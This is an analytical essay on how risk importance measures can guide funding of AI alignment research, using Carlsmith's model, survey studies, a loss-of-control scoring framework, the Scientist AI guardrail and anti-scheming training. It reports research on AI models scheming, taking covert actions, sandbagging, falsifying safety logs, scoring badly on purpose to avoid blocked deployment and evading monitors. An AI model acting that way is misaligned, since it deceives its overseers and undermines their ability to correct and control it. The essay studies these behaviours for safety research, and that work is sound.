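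Even this small addition would break the tie in FV. If all the extra risk bypassed premise 3, removing that premise would leave one or two percentage points of risk, and its FV would fall to between 0.72 and 0.84. Premises 4 to 6 would stay at 1, so alignment difficulty would rank below all of them because of an adjustment that Carlsmith called unprincipled and within the noise.

The same commenter suspected Carlsmith of the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone divides a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and gets a total that is too low. He replied that refusing to divide a claim can hide how many things it requires. Carlsmith also added an appendix that uses fewer premises, in both positive and negative forms. This is a reasonable check on the total, but RAW values from the shorter version would not be comparable with those from the longer one.

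### Uncertainty in the probabilities

In 2023 the MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) published an interactive version of the model in Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating influence diagrams. Users set the six probabilities with sliders and can compare their results with estimates from reviewers recruited by Open Philanthropy. The reviewers' median was 9.15%, but they disagreed widely, and a few entries are blank because the reviewer rejected Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. Users can also give weight to broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions about transformative technology.

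The project's main sensitivity test replaced each of Carlsmith's six probabilities with a range and then widened the ranges. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. For example, if two premises each have a probability equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, the product is 0.01, 0.07, 0.07 or 0.49. The median is 0.07, but the mean is 0.16, the product of the two mean probabilities, 0.4 and 0.4. Someone deciding by expected harm should use the mean, so wider uncertainty alone is not a reason to be less concerned.

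That result depends on treating the two premises as independent. If they were always high together or low together, their product would be 0.49 or 0.01, and the mean would rise to 0.25. The MTAIR team thought estimates of the premises were probably related, but its model treats them as independent. The test also widened all six ranges by the same amount, so it could not show which premise most deserved study.

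For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Froolow surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that advanced AI would be invented, and added a step to distinguish AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by randomly drawing one respondent's answer to each question. Their geometric mean was 1.6%, and about half were below 3%, but around 5% of the probability lay in worlds where the risk was 50% or more.

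Froolow's essay presents 1.6% as its best estimate, but this figure is hard to defend for a decision about expected harm because a geometric mean gives very small products a lot of influence. The MTAIR analysis explains why the lower figure does not mean lower expected risk. Drawing answers at random also breaks any link between one person's answers to different questions, which Froolow acknowledges as a weakness. Merging some of the steps left the geometric mean about the same but made very low-risk worlds less common.

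The comparison between forecasts below 3% and forecasts above 35% is more useful for a funder. Apart from the question about deliberate misuse, the question that best separated the two groups was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to disempower humanity. Elsewhere the essay identifies the best separator as whether alignment turns out to be easy, so the ranking is not entirely settled. But the ranking is based on how much people's answers vary, whereas RAW uses only the probability itself. That variation is relevant to the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision that the finding could change.

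The survey also shows that RAW is lower when respondents think failure is more likely. Respondents as a whole gave an average probability of 0.57 that containment would fail, for a RAW of 1.75, the highest of the six premises. The self-described experts gave 0.76, for a RAW of 1.32. For them, the premise with the highest RAW is that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task.

### Adding time to the model

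Froolow's companion essay on model structure, an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, changes the structure of Carlsmith's model instead of its inputs. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of steps that have no dates apart from the 2070 deadline, so his model cannot represent a solution to alignment arriving partway through. The companion model simulates which of three outcomes happens first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe, or a solution to alignment complete enough to end the danger. It draws dates for each stage from the survey, runs the simulation thousands of times and counts how often each outcome comes first.

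Adding time to the model lowered the estimated risk from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. Froolow fixed the probabilities of the individual steps at their averages so that the drop would come from the new structure. About a fifth of survey respondents expected alignment to be solved before a catastrophe. A model based on medians would miss this possibility, because the median date for solving alignment, 2060, was slightly later than the median date for catastrophe. Some of the 3.1-percentage-point drop went to other disasters, such as nuclear war, rather than to survival.

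In FV terms, the race adds to the chain the event that nothing else happens first, with a probability of roughly 6.7/9.8, or 0.68. Carlsmith's version has no such event, so FV and RAW can't be calculated for it there. Froolow warns against relying on the exact numbers. The model treats alignment as a problem that researchers solve once and completely, and it assumes that time is the limit, when the real limit could be money or expertise.

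### The 2026 three-factor framework

Researchers still build products of this kind, now with test results in place of personal probabilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, divide loss of control into misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E). They score AI models on 29 tasks covering 13 aspects of these factors, average the aspect scores within each factor, and multiply:

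LoC = M × C × E

The 13 tested models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. The score is an index rather than a probability of disaster, but the same arithmetic applies. If any factor is zero, the score is zero, so all three factors have an FV of 1. Each factor's RAW is again the reciprocal of its value. One of Alibaba's Qwen models had a motive score of 0.29 when it answered directly and 0.39 when it reasoned first. This increase in misaligned motive lowers the factor's RAW from 3.4 to 2.6.

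Aspects within a factor can have different FVs because the framework averages their scores. An aspect's FV is its share of the factor's total, since removing the aspect lowers the factor by that share. For monitoring evasion, the average score was 0.71 for situational awareness and 0.18 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In a model with those scores, awareness has almost four times the FV of sandbagging. Yet Huang and colleagues found that nearly all frontier models recognise monitoring and differ mainly in whether they act against it. FV also depends on the number of aspects in a factor. Capability has three and the other factors have five each, so the average FV is 1/3 for an aspect of capability and 1/5 for an aspect of motive.

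To validate the score, Huang and colleagues ran 400 simulated cases and counted a failure when an AI agent carried out the harmful act without the monitor noticing. Across the 13 models, average failure rates correlated at 0.84 with the overall score, while the correlation for individual scenarios was 0.57. This is decent evidence that the index tracks behaviour in the simulations. However, in at least one scenario the system prompt included an instruction to hide the material, so some failures may reflect obedience more than the agent's own motives.

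They also tested interventions on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and those results are much closer to what a funder needs. Extra training against the model's three worst motive aspects cut the failure rate from 0.32 to 0.25. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect cut it only to 0.30, and the two together cut it to 0.22. All three factors have the same FV, but the training removed 22% of failures and the better-informed monitor removed 6%. The researchers did not try to reduce the third factor, capability, because that would have made the model less useful.

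Training only against the highest-scoring aspect of the motive factor left the failure rate at 0.28. Training against all five aspects did no better than training against the worst three and damaged general performance more.

### Exposing disagreement and allocating money

A defender of Carlsmith could say that these criticisms fault his model for not doing something he never intended it to do. He writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that he is not addressing which interventions could lower the risk or how they compare with other work. In his replies to critics, he describes the numbers as informal best guesses that let people agree or disagree in more detail than an overall estimate would. He treated them as uncertain, giving a range of 0.1% to 40% for the total.

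The defence is reasonable for Carlsmith's estimate. Two people with very different totals can use his list to find their main disagreement, such as whether humans could regain control, and for that purpose it does not matter that every premise has an FV of 1. The defence works less well for the later models. The MTAIR team hoped such models would help estimate the value of policies for reducing risk, and *'Dissolving' AI Risk* recommends that funders spend more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and less on forecasting when advanced AI will arrive.

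Wide disagreement about containment makes an answer valuable, but that advice also assumes that a study could produce one before the decision has to be made. None of these models includes that assumption, so a funder has to judge it separately.

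## Scientist AI, a safeguard absent from current risk models

Some alignment research aims to build a safeguard that no AI developer has today. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a prominent example, Scientist AI, as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind current AI models, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI.

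### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. According to an overview on LawZero's research page, agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the ways a system can act on the world. Scientist AI is designed to have high intelligence but limited goal-directedness and affordances.

The two main parts of the 2025 proposal are a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues foresaw three uses: speeding up scientific research, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping people build more capable AI more safely. Only checking agents' actions is a safeguard in the risk-model sense. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability that the action would cause various harms,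 and block the action if the risk was above a limit that people had set.

A predictor with aims of its own would be a poor guardrail, because it could approve harmful actions that served those aims. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that ordinary training could produce such aims in two ways. Language models learn to imitate people, including their drives, and developers then reward them for answers that evaluators like. The proposed design has three stages:

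- Preparing the data ("contextualization"): if a newspaper says that a drug works, the data record that this newspaper made the claim on a certain date. The data state something as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, a computation, a proof or a hypothesis to be tested. The predictor then has to explain human opinions and goals instead of adopting them.
- Training: the predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows for each statement from the data and a set of starting assumptions. Nothing in training rewards it for what happens in the world after it gives an answer.
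- Deployment: separate code that people can audit carries out any actions. It withholds an answer if releasing it would multiply the predicted odds of harm by more than a set factor.

Like RAW, the test in the last stage uses a ratio, so it does not reflect how large the risk was to begin with.

The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that few possible predictors do this and that training does not push towards them. The proof does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, or the safety of agents built around the predictor. The paper also gives only requirements for the contextualization step, not a finished algorithm.

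LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July 2026, still only proposed experiments to test the assumptions. Later that month, LawZero (2026) said that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

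### Scoring a safeguard that does not exist

The four-event model has no event for the failure of such a guardrail. FV and RAW are properties of events, so the proposal has no score under either, and a funder who ranked research by either measure would never consider it.

The obvious repair is to add an event S, meaning that the guardrail fails to block the harmful act. Since there is no guardrail yet, S has a probability of 1. If the guardrail would check AI models both in deployment and in internal use, S belongs to every minimal cut set. These become {M, A, D, S} and {M, E, S}, and the total risk is:

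R = S × M × (1 − (1 − A × D) × (1 − E))

With S at 1, R is still 0.0138. A perfect guardrail would remove all of this risk, so S has an FV of 1, the highest possible value. Because S is already 1, making it certain changes nothing, so its RAW is also 1, the lowest possible value for that measure. The proposal therefore ties for first under FV and comes last under RAW.

Neither score depends on how well the guardrail would work. One that stopped 99% of harmful acts, one that stopped 1% and one that nobody could build would all have an FV of 1 and a RAW of 1. Any imaginary safeguard an analyst added to the model would get the same scores.

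FV does at least measure how much of the risk a new safeguard could affect. If the guardrail checked only deployment, S would have an FV of 0.71, the same as the audit and the monitoring. When an event has a probability of 1, lowering that probability to f reduces risk by:

(1 − f) × FV × R

The safeguard could therefore reduce risk by at most FV × R. The analyst still has to estimate f, the share of harmful acts that the guardrail would miss, using information from outside the model.

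The alternative is to recalculate the whole model with the safeguard in place. If the guardrail misses 30% of harmful acts on both routes, total risk falls by 70%, from 0.0138 to 0.0041. If it works only in deployment, risk falls by about half, to 0.0069. These figures assume that the guardrail's failures are independent of the other events in the model. If it tended to miss the same acts as the existing monitoring, the reduction would be smaller.

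A new safeguard can also add a route to harm. If there were a 0.5% chance that the guardrail itself causes the harm, perhaps because it has hidden goals after all, total risk would be 0.0091 instead of 0.0041, and more than half of the benefit would be lost. The 2026 proof is mainly relevant to this danger. It is much less relevant to the 30% miss rate, because an honest predictor can still fail to recognise a harmful act.

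### Success, adoption and the cost to performance

The reduction of 0.0097 assumes that the guardrail exists and that developers use it. Before the research begins, a funder has to allow for failure at either step:

Expected reduction = P(research succeeds) × P(developers adopt the result) × (risk without it − risk with it)

The second probability assumes that the research has succeeded. If the chance of success is 20% and the chance of adoption is 25%, the expected reduction is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.0097, or about 0.0005. That is one twentieth of the reduction from a working guardrail that everyone uses, and 3.5% of the present risk.

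Whether developers adopt Scientist AI depends heavily on how much performance they lose by using it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared Scientist AI with six other alignment techniques and concluded that the "safety tax" is a central way in which it could fail. The safety tax is whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe, usually performance. They expect AI systems trained this way to be substantially less capable than conventional ones for the foreseeable future, which would give developers strong reasons to use something else even if Scientist AI were safe.

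LawZero claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" because the honesty that makes the predictor accurate also makes deception unlikely. This does not really answer Dung and Mai, because the claim is only about the predictor. A predictor could be both accurate and safe and still be less useful to a company than a competitor's agent.

The tax should be lower if developers use Scientist AI only as a guardrail, because they can keep their own agents. But every check would take time and computing power, and the guardrail would block some harmless actions. A stricter limit on acceptable risk would block more actions, both harmful and harmless. The table compares three invented versions of the guardrail. Each covers both routes, and the research behind each has a 20% chance of success.

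| Version | Harmful acts missed | Chance of adoption | Reduction if adopted | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, interrupts work often | 10% | 10% | 0.0124 | 0.0002 |
| Moderate | 30% | 60% | 0.0097 | 0.0012 |
| Light, interrupts work rarely | 60% | 90% | 0.0055 | 0.0010 |

The strict version would prevent the most harm if developers used it, but its expected benefit is about a fifth of the moderate version's. Even the light version, which misses most harmful acts, has four times the expected benefit of the strict one. If engineers made the strict version less disruptive and its chance of adoption rose to 60%, its expected reduction would be 0.0015, the highest of any version, even though the guardrail would detect no more harmful acts than before. S would have an FV and a RAW of 1 throughout.

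The guardrail's benefit also depends on which developers adopt it. Suppose the adopters train 60% of all AI models and 10% of their models are misaligned, while other developers train the remaining 40% and 35% of theirs are misaligned. The average is still 20%, as in the four-event model, but the adopters account for only 30% of the risk. A guardrail that stops 70% of harmful acts would then reduce total risk by 21%, half the 42% we would get by multiplying 70% by the adopters' share of models. If careful developers are the most willing to accept lower performance, which seems likely, estimates based only on the adoption rate overstate the benefit.

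Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could be better placed to develop Scientist AI because they face less competitive pressure. The Canadian and German funding is public and may make the research more likely to succeed, but private companies would still decide whether to put the guardrail between their agents and their customers. Dung and Mai also want political action to make developers more willing and able to bear a safety tax. Doubling the chance of adoption has the same effect on the expected reduction in risk as doubling the chance of success, so a funder should find out which would cost less.

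### How nuclear plants value additions

Nuclear operators have long had a method for valuing equipment that their plants do not yet have. When they apply to renew a plant's operating licence in the United States, they analyse "severe accident mitigation alternatives". These are possible changes to equipment or procedures that would prevent core damage or limit a release of radioactive material. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Severe Accident Mitigation Alternatives (SAMA) Analysis Guidance Document* (2005) describes the steps:

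1. Calculate the plant's present accident risk, including the radiation dose to people within 50 miles and the economic damage.
2. Convert this risk to dollars. The total is the "maximum benefit", the value of a change that eliminated all of the risk.
3. List possible changes, using importance measures, earlier studies of the plant and standard industry lists.
4. Remove changes that do not fit the plant, that it has already made, or that would clearly cost more than the maximum benefit.
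5. Estimate how much each remaining change would reduce the risk, and compare the value of that reduction with the full cost, including maintenance and training.

According to the guidance, importance measures "play a key role" in the third step because a change is unlikely to be worth its cost if it only addresses events that contribute little to risk. The analyst determines the value of a change by recalculating the plant's risk as if the change had already been made, not from the importance measures.

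The guidance illustrates the second step with figures for an invented plant. Accidents at the plant cause an average public radiation dose of 9 person-rem a year, a unit that adds up the doses of everyone exposed. At $2,000 per person-rem, that dose amounts to $18,000 a year, and economic damage outside the plant adds $21,000. To get the present value over 20 years at a 7% discount rate, the analyst multiplies the annual figures by 10.76, which gives about $420,000. The radiation dose to workers adds less than $400. Economic losses at the plant itself are a separate item.

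If fires and other external hazards double the risk, as in another of the guidance's examples, the figure rises to about $840,000. This is the most any change could be worth, leaving aside losses at the plant, and is the dollar equivalent of FV × R for a safeguard that covers every route to harm. A new pump that removed 40% of the risk would be worth $336,000, which the operator would compare with the cost of buying, installing and maintaining it. The guidance also calls for a calculation at a 3% discount rate, which would raise these values by about 40%.

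An analysis of a real plant has to include many more details. The *Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant Application for Renewed Operating License*, for a reactor in Minnesota, has separate sections on fires, earthquakes, high winds and flooding in its analysis of alternatives. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, past analyses suggest that most worthwhile changes are new procedures and minor hardware modifications.

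The nuclear calculation does not include a probability of research success, because engineers already know how to install a pump or rewrite a procedure. Nor does it include a probability of adoption, because the operator that pays for the analysis also controls the plant. Where a worthwhile change concerns ageing equipment, the guidance assumes the operator will make it by the start of the renewed licence period. A research funder can use the same method to value a guardrail, but has to multiply the result by both probabilities.

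### Guessing the probabilities

An engineer could object that this adds false precision. Nobody has data on how often an unbuilt guardrail fails, and the chances of research success and adoption are matters of opinion. The result could simply reflect a funder's enthusiasm for a project.

Any single estimate of Scientist AI's value is open to fair objection, but leaving the safeguard out of a risk model amounts to guessing that its value is zero, without defending the guess. The model gives the same answer as one in which the research is certain to fail or developers are certain to ignore it.

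Ranges can express the uncertainty more honestly. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends that assessors use coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, where historical data are scarce or absent, and that they record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Suppose a funder puts the chance of research success between 3% and 30%, the chance of adoption between 10% and 90%, and the guardrail's miss rate between 10% and 90%. The expected reduction is then between 0.000004 and 0.0034. The upper figure is about 800 times the lower one, which is too wide a range for a ranking, but it does show that even on the most favourable assumptions the project would remove about a quarter of present risk.

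Working backwards from the decision is often easier. If the same money could reduce risk by 0.0005 elsewhere, a guardrail that misses 30% of harmful acts is the better choice only if its chance of success multiplied by its chance of adoption exceeds about 5.2%. A 20% chance of success and a 25% chance of adoption give 5%, which is slightly too low. The funder only has to judge whether the product exceeds the threshold, so people who disagree about the exact probabilities may still agree on the decision.

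Zero is still a reasonable guess for most untested ideas. If every applicant could claim a 10% chance of inventing a nearly perfect safeguard, the boldest claims would rank highest. A funder can guard against this by asking every applicant for the same kind of evidence, such as tests of individual components or signs that developers would accept the cost. For Scientist AI, the most useful results from the planned 2027 demonstrations would be the share of harmful actions that the guardrail misses and the share of harmless ones that it blocks. The first would replace the guess of 30%, and the second would help show whether developers are likely to use the guardrail.

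## Anti-scheming training and the size of the change research makes

Research on an event already in a risk model avoids the problem that Scientist AI posed, because the event has an FV and a RAW. The value of the research still depends on how much it changes the event's probability, and neither measure includes the size of that change. Experiments on deception in OpenAI's models suggest that the change can be very large and can vary greatly between tests.

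### What the training changed

An AI model is scheming if it appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt to train scheming out of o3 and o4-mini, two models from April 2025. OpenAI did most of the training, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, led the evaluations.

The researchers used "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, as a proxy for scheming. They trained both models to read a written specification and reason about it before acting. Under the specification, a model must not take covert actions or use strategic deception, must treat doubtful cases as violations, and must refuse and report the problem if it cannot comply. OpenAI hoped that a model reasoning from general principles would also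 apply them in unfamiliar situations, whereas simply punishing deception might teach it to avoid getting caught.

The researchers tested this on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, built by different people and with different methods than the training environments. The rate of covert actions fell by about 97% for both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but rare, serious failures remained.

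The same training had a smaller effect in conversations chosen to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, where deception fell by 55%, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this rate differently, so the two results are not directly comparable. It also said it did not fully understand why the reduction was not larger. One possible reason is that models behave better when they recognise a test. If the researchers could not fully explain the size of the effect after the experiment, a funder would have had little basis for forecasting it beforehand.

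Suppose, for illustration, that similar training reduced the probability of misalignment (M) in the four-event model. A 97% cut would lower total risk from 0.0138 to 0.0004, while a 55% cut would lower it only to 0.0062. But OpenAI also warns that training may only teach a model to hide its scheming better, which looks the same from outside. If M stayed at 0.2 and the audit's miss rate (A) rose from 0.5 to 0.9, total risk would rise to 0.0216. M has an FV of 1 in all three cases.

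Later work gives more reason to doubt that a kind of training has one typical effect. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI compared o3 late in its capability training with the version it deployed after alignment training. This was the ordinary o3, not the experimental anti-scheming version. In a test of whether the model would falsify safety logs, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, the rate of misaligned actions, such as deliberately scoring badly, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

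### What each measure assumes

The effect of changing one probability is easy to calculate. In terms of an event's probability p and its Birnbaum importance B, total risk is:

R = R(0) + p × B

If research changes p to q and changes nothing else, R(0) and B stay the same, so the change in total risk is exactly B × (q − p).

Birnbaum importance works for changes of any size to a single event with an independent probability, although analysts often describe it as a measure for small changes, as Borgonovo and Smith (2012) do in *Importance measures with finite changes*. Borgonovo and Smith (2011), in *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, prove that total risk in such models is multilinear, meaning that it is a straight-line function of each probability when the others are fixed, so the slope stays the same however large the change. If research cut the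 monitoring's miss rate (D) from 0.1 to 0.003, about as large a proportional cut as in the anti-scheming study, the formula would give a risk reduction of 0.098 × 0.097 = 0.0095, the same as recalculating the whole model.

The condition that nothing else changes is hard to meet in AI. For example, training might eliminate the deceptive models that are easiest to catch and leave a smaller number that audits are more likely to miss. Both M and A would then change, so the Birnbaum importance of M alone would not be enough to calculate the change in risk.

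If each project affects one event and costs the same, a funder should rank projects by B × (p − q). Ranking by an importance measure is a shortcut that gives the same order if the cuts in probability follow a particular pattern. FV × R equals B × p, so ranking by FV is correct if every project cuts its event's probability by the same percentage. RAW ranks events by B × (1 − p), which is correct if the absolute cuts are proportional to 1 − p, so that research achieves the most on failures that are already rare. The table gives an example of each pattern.

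| Ranking measure | Assumed pattern of cuts | M, from 20% | A, from 50% | D, from 10% | E, from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | Same number of percentage points | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| FV | Same percentage of the present value | 2 points | 5 points | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| RAW | Proportional to 1 − p | 1.6 points | 1 point | 1.8 points | 1.96 points |

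The pattern for RAW is the least plausible. Harm in internal use (E) has a probability of only 2%, so research can lower it by at most 2 percentage points. Even if research eliminated that harm, the cuts would stay in proportion only if research on the audit lowered its 50% miss rate by about 1 point.

The pattern for FV seems more reasonable, and a funder with no information about any project might start by assuming it. But it is still a substantive claim about research, and the anti-scheming results do not support it, since even a single training method reduced two measures of deception by very different percentages.

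### The differential importance measure

Emanuele Borgonovo and George Apostolakis proposed a measure that makes the assumed changes explicit. Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, intended it for proposed changes that affect the properties of components and several basic events. The differential importance measure (DIM) is an event's share of the total change in risk when all the probabilities change by small amounts:

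DIM of event i = (Bᵢ × dpᵢ) / (sum of B × dp over all events)

The analyst has to specify dp, the small change in each probability. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, shows that equal absolute changes reproduce the Birnbaum ranking and equal percentage changes reproduce the FV ranking. For the four-event model, the shares are:

| Event | DIM with equal absolute changes | DIM with equal percentage changes |
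|---|---|---|
| M, model misaligned | 18.3% | 37.1% |
| A, audit misses | 5.2% | 26.3% |
| D, monitoring misses | 26.0% | 26.3% |
| E, harm in internal use | 50.5% | 10.2% |

E ranks first in the first column and last in the second, although both columns use the same risk model. A funder who uses FV has chosen the second column, perhaps without realising it.

DIM is also additive, so the importance of a group is the sum of its members' shares, and the shares of all events add up to 100%, apart from rounding. With equal percentage changes, A and D together account for 52.7% of a small change in total risk. FV values can't be read as shares in this way, because they add up to 2.7 for the four events rather than 1.

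DIM can also compare quantities with different units. In an example by Borgonovo and Smith, accidents start at a rate of 0.1 a year and the only barrier fails with probability 0.1. Both have a Birnbaum importance of 0.1, but this does not show that they are equally important, because one figure is for a change in a yearly rate and the other is for a change in a probability. A model of AI misuse would have the same problem if it multiplied the number of attempted attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds. Once the analyst specifies how much each quantity might change, DIM can compare the resulting changes in total risk, which have the same units.

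DIM is limited to small changes. For a single event, B × dp is exact even when the change is large, but the sum in the denominator no longer equals the total change in risk when several probabilities change by large amounts.

### When several probabilities change

The combined effect of two changes to the same route usually does not equal the sum of their separate effects. Halving the audit's miss rate reduces total risk by 0.0049, and so does halving the monitoring's. Doing both reduces it by only 0.0074, because the chance of both safeguards failing falls from 0.05 to 0.0125. Adding the separate reductions gives 0.0098, the entire risk from deployment, and would wrongly imply that the two projects together close that route. The difference between 0.0098 and 0.0074, about 0.0025, is the interaction between the two projects.

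The error grows with the size of the changes. If the miss rates of both safeguards fall by a fraction s, adding the separate reductions overstates the joint reduction by s / (2 − s). The overstatement is 5% for cuts of 10%, 33% for cuts of 50%, and 94% for cuts of 97%.

A single research result can cause the same problem if it changes several events. Suppose two safety checks use the same type of detector on different evidence. Each check misses a harmful act with probability t, the misses are independent, and harm requires both to miss, so total risk is proportional to t². If research improves the detector and lowers t from 0.3 to 0.1, t² falls from 0.09 to 0.01. The derivative of t² at 0.3 is 0.6, so multiplying it by the change of 0.2 predicts a fall of 0.12, which would leave t² at an impossible −0.03.

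Risk is linear in each check's miss probability when the other is fixed, but the new detector changes both at once. Changing either probability alone would reduce risk by 0.06. Adding these two effects gives 0.12, and subtracting the interaction, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, gives the true reduction of 0.08. An analyst valuing the detector research should therefore recalculate the model with the new value of t. If the two checks always missed the same acts, the second would add no protection, and total risk would instead be proportional to t.

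### Finite-change indices

Borgonovo's finite-change indices handle changes of any size by comparing two complete versions of the model: one with the present probabilities and one with the probabilities that the analyst thinks research could achieve. Each event has three indices:

- The first-order index is the change in total risk if only this event moves to its new probability.
- The total index is the part of the overall change that disappears if every event except this one moves.
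- The interaction index is the total index minus the first-order index.

*A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) explains how to calculate them with few calculations. A model with 30 parameters has more than a billion possible interactions, too many to examine separately, so the analyst instead changes each parameter alone from its present value, then starts with all the parameters changed and returns each one alone to its old value. With n parameters, this takes at most 2n + 2 calculations, or ten for the four-event model.

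*Total Order Reliability in PSA* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2010) gives an example in which the component with the lowest FV contributes most to the change in risk because the components change by different amounts. The system fails if at least two of its three components fail. The components have failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and FVs of 0.39, 0.69 and 0.80. If all three probabilities rise by 10%, the components' total indices, as shares of the change in risk, follow the same order as their FVs. If the first probability doubles instead and the other two still rise by 10%, the shares are 73%, 14% and 18%. They add up to slightly more than 100% because of interactions.

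The same reversal can happen with improvements. The next table uses invented attainable probabilities for a world in which alignment is difficult, tests can improve somewhat, and better access controls could remove most of the risk in internal use.

| Event | FV | Present and attainable probability | Percentage cut | Reduction in risk alone | Reduction lost if this project is dropped from all four |
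|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, model misaligned | 1 | 0.2 to 0.19 | 5% | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| A, audit misses | 0.71 | 0.5 to 0.4 | 20% | 0.0020 | 0.0013 |
| D, monitoring misses | 0.71 | 0.1 to 0.07 | 30% | 0.0029 | 0.0023 |
| E, harm in internal use | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.002 | 90% | 0.0034 | 0.0033 |

FV ranks misalignment first and internal use last, but the actual benefits are in the opposite order. The last two columns show the first-order and total indices as reductions. Together, the four projects lower total risk from 0.0138 to 0.0057, a reduction of 0.0081, while their separate reductions add up to 0.0090. If the other projects succeed, the misalignment project loses more than half of its value because there is less harm left for it to prevent, while the internal-use project loses only 3%.

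Borgonovo and Smith also suggest testing whether an analysis needs to include interactions. The analyst gradually increases the assumed changes and looks for the point where interactions account for a substantial part of any event's total effect. Simpler measures are good enough for changes below that point. When they applied their methods to a NASA model of a lunar mission, they found that ignoring interactions could lead managers to focus on the wrong components.

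### Estimating attainable change

Finite-change indices calculate the effect of changes that the analyst specifies. In a nuclear plant, those changes may come from an engineering proposal, such as replacing a pump with one whose failure rate is known, but a funder of alignment research has to estimate the attainable probability before the work begins.

Past results are a starting point for estimating the effect of new research, but they vary widely, even for a single method such as the anti-scheming training. In the loss-of-control simulations by Huang and colleagues, extra training cut failures by 22%, and better instructions for the monitor cut them by 6%. Failed projects are less likely to be published, so an average of published results is probably too optimistic.

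A small pilot study gives more specific evidence if its test resembles the situation in the risk model. The anti-scheming study is a good example to follow in one respect, because other researchers built its test environments independently. It also shows the danger of using only one kind of test, since a funder who had seen the 97% cut but not the 55% one would have expected far more from the method.

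The change also has to last until deployment. Krakovna (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, built a model with traits that could plausibly emerge during ordinary training, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for good work and for following a policy. The reward did not favour scheming, but the gap between the model's monitored and unmonitored compliance with the policy grew in all three training environments. This suggests that a funder should ask for a new measurement after any further training. It does not show that OpenAI's gains would disappear, because Krakovna gave the model those traits deliberately and did not start from a model with anti-scheming training.

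Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) raises a similar concern about models that learn to satisfy whatever grades them instead of doing what their developers intended. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish them, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents that gave them different information about what the grader rewards. They found that reinforcement learning of the kind used for commercial models increases reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also lists tests of a near-final version of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, which found low rates of covert deception, similar to those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Those tests did not isolate the effect of anti-scheming training, so a funder cannot use them to determine how much of the original reduction lasted.

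Expert judgement has to fill the remaining gaps. It would be better to ask experts how probable misalignment would be with and without funding for a particular project than to ask how important misalignment is, which would reproduce the problem with FV. As with Scientist AI, the experts may only need to judge whether a project could pass a threshold. In the invented example above, the project on misalignment would match the one on internal use if it cut M by about 25%.

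If a project affects only one event, the funder needs only the average cut in that event's probability to calculate the expected reduction in total risk, because total risk is a straight-line function of that probability. Suppose experts think a project on misalignment has a 50% chance of achieving nothing, a 30% chance of cutting M by 55% and a 20% chance of cutting it by 97%. The average cut is 36%, which gives an expected reduction of 0.0050 and ranks the project above the one on internal use. Ranking it by its most likely outcome, no effect, would put it last.

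When a research result affects several events, the funder would have to recalculate the model for each possible result and then average the risks, because the average result alone can give the wrong risk. If the shared detector's miss rate after research is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, its average is 0.2, whose square is 0.04. The average of the two squares is 0.05, so using the average miss rate would understate the remaining risk by a fifth.

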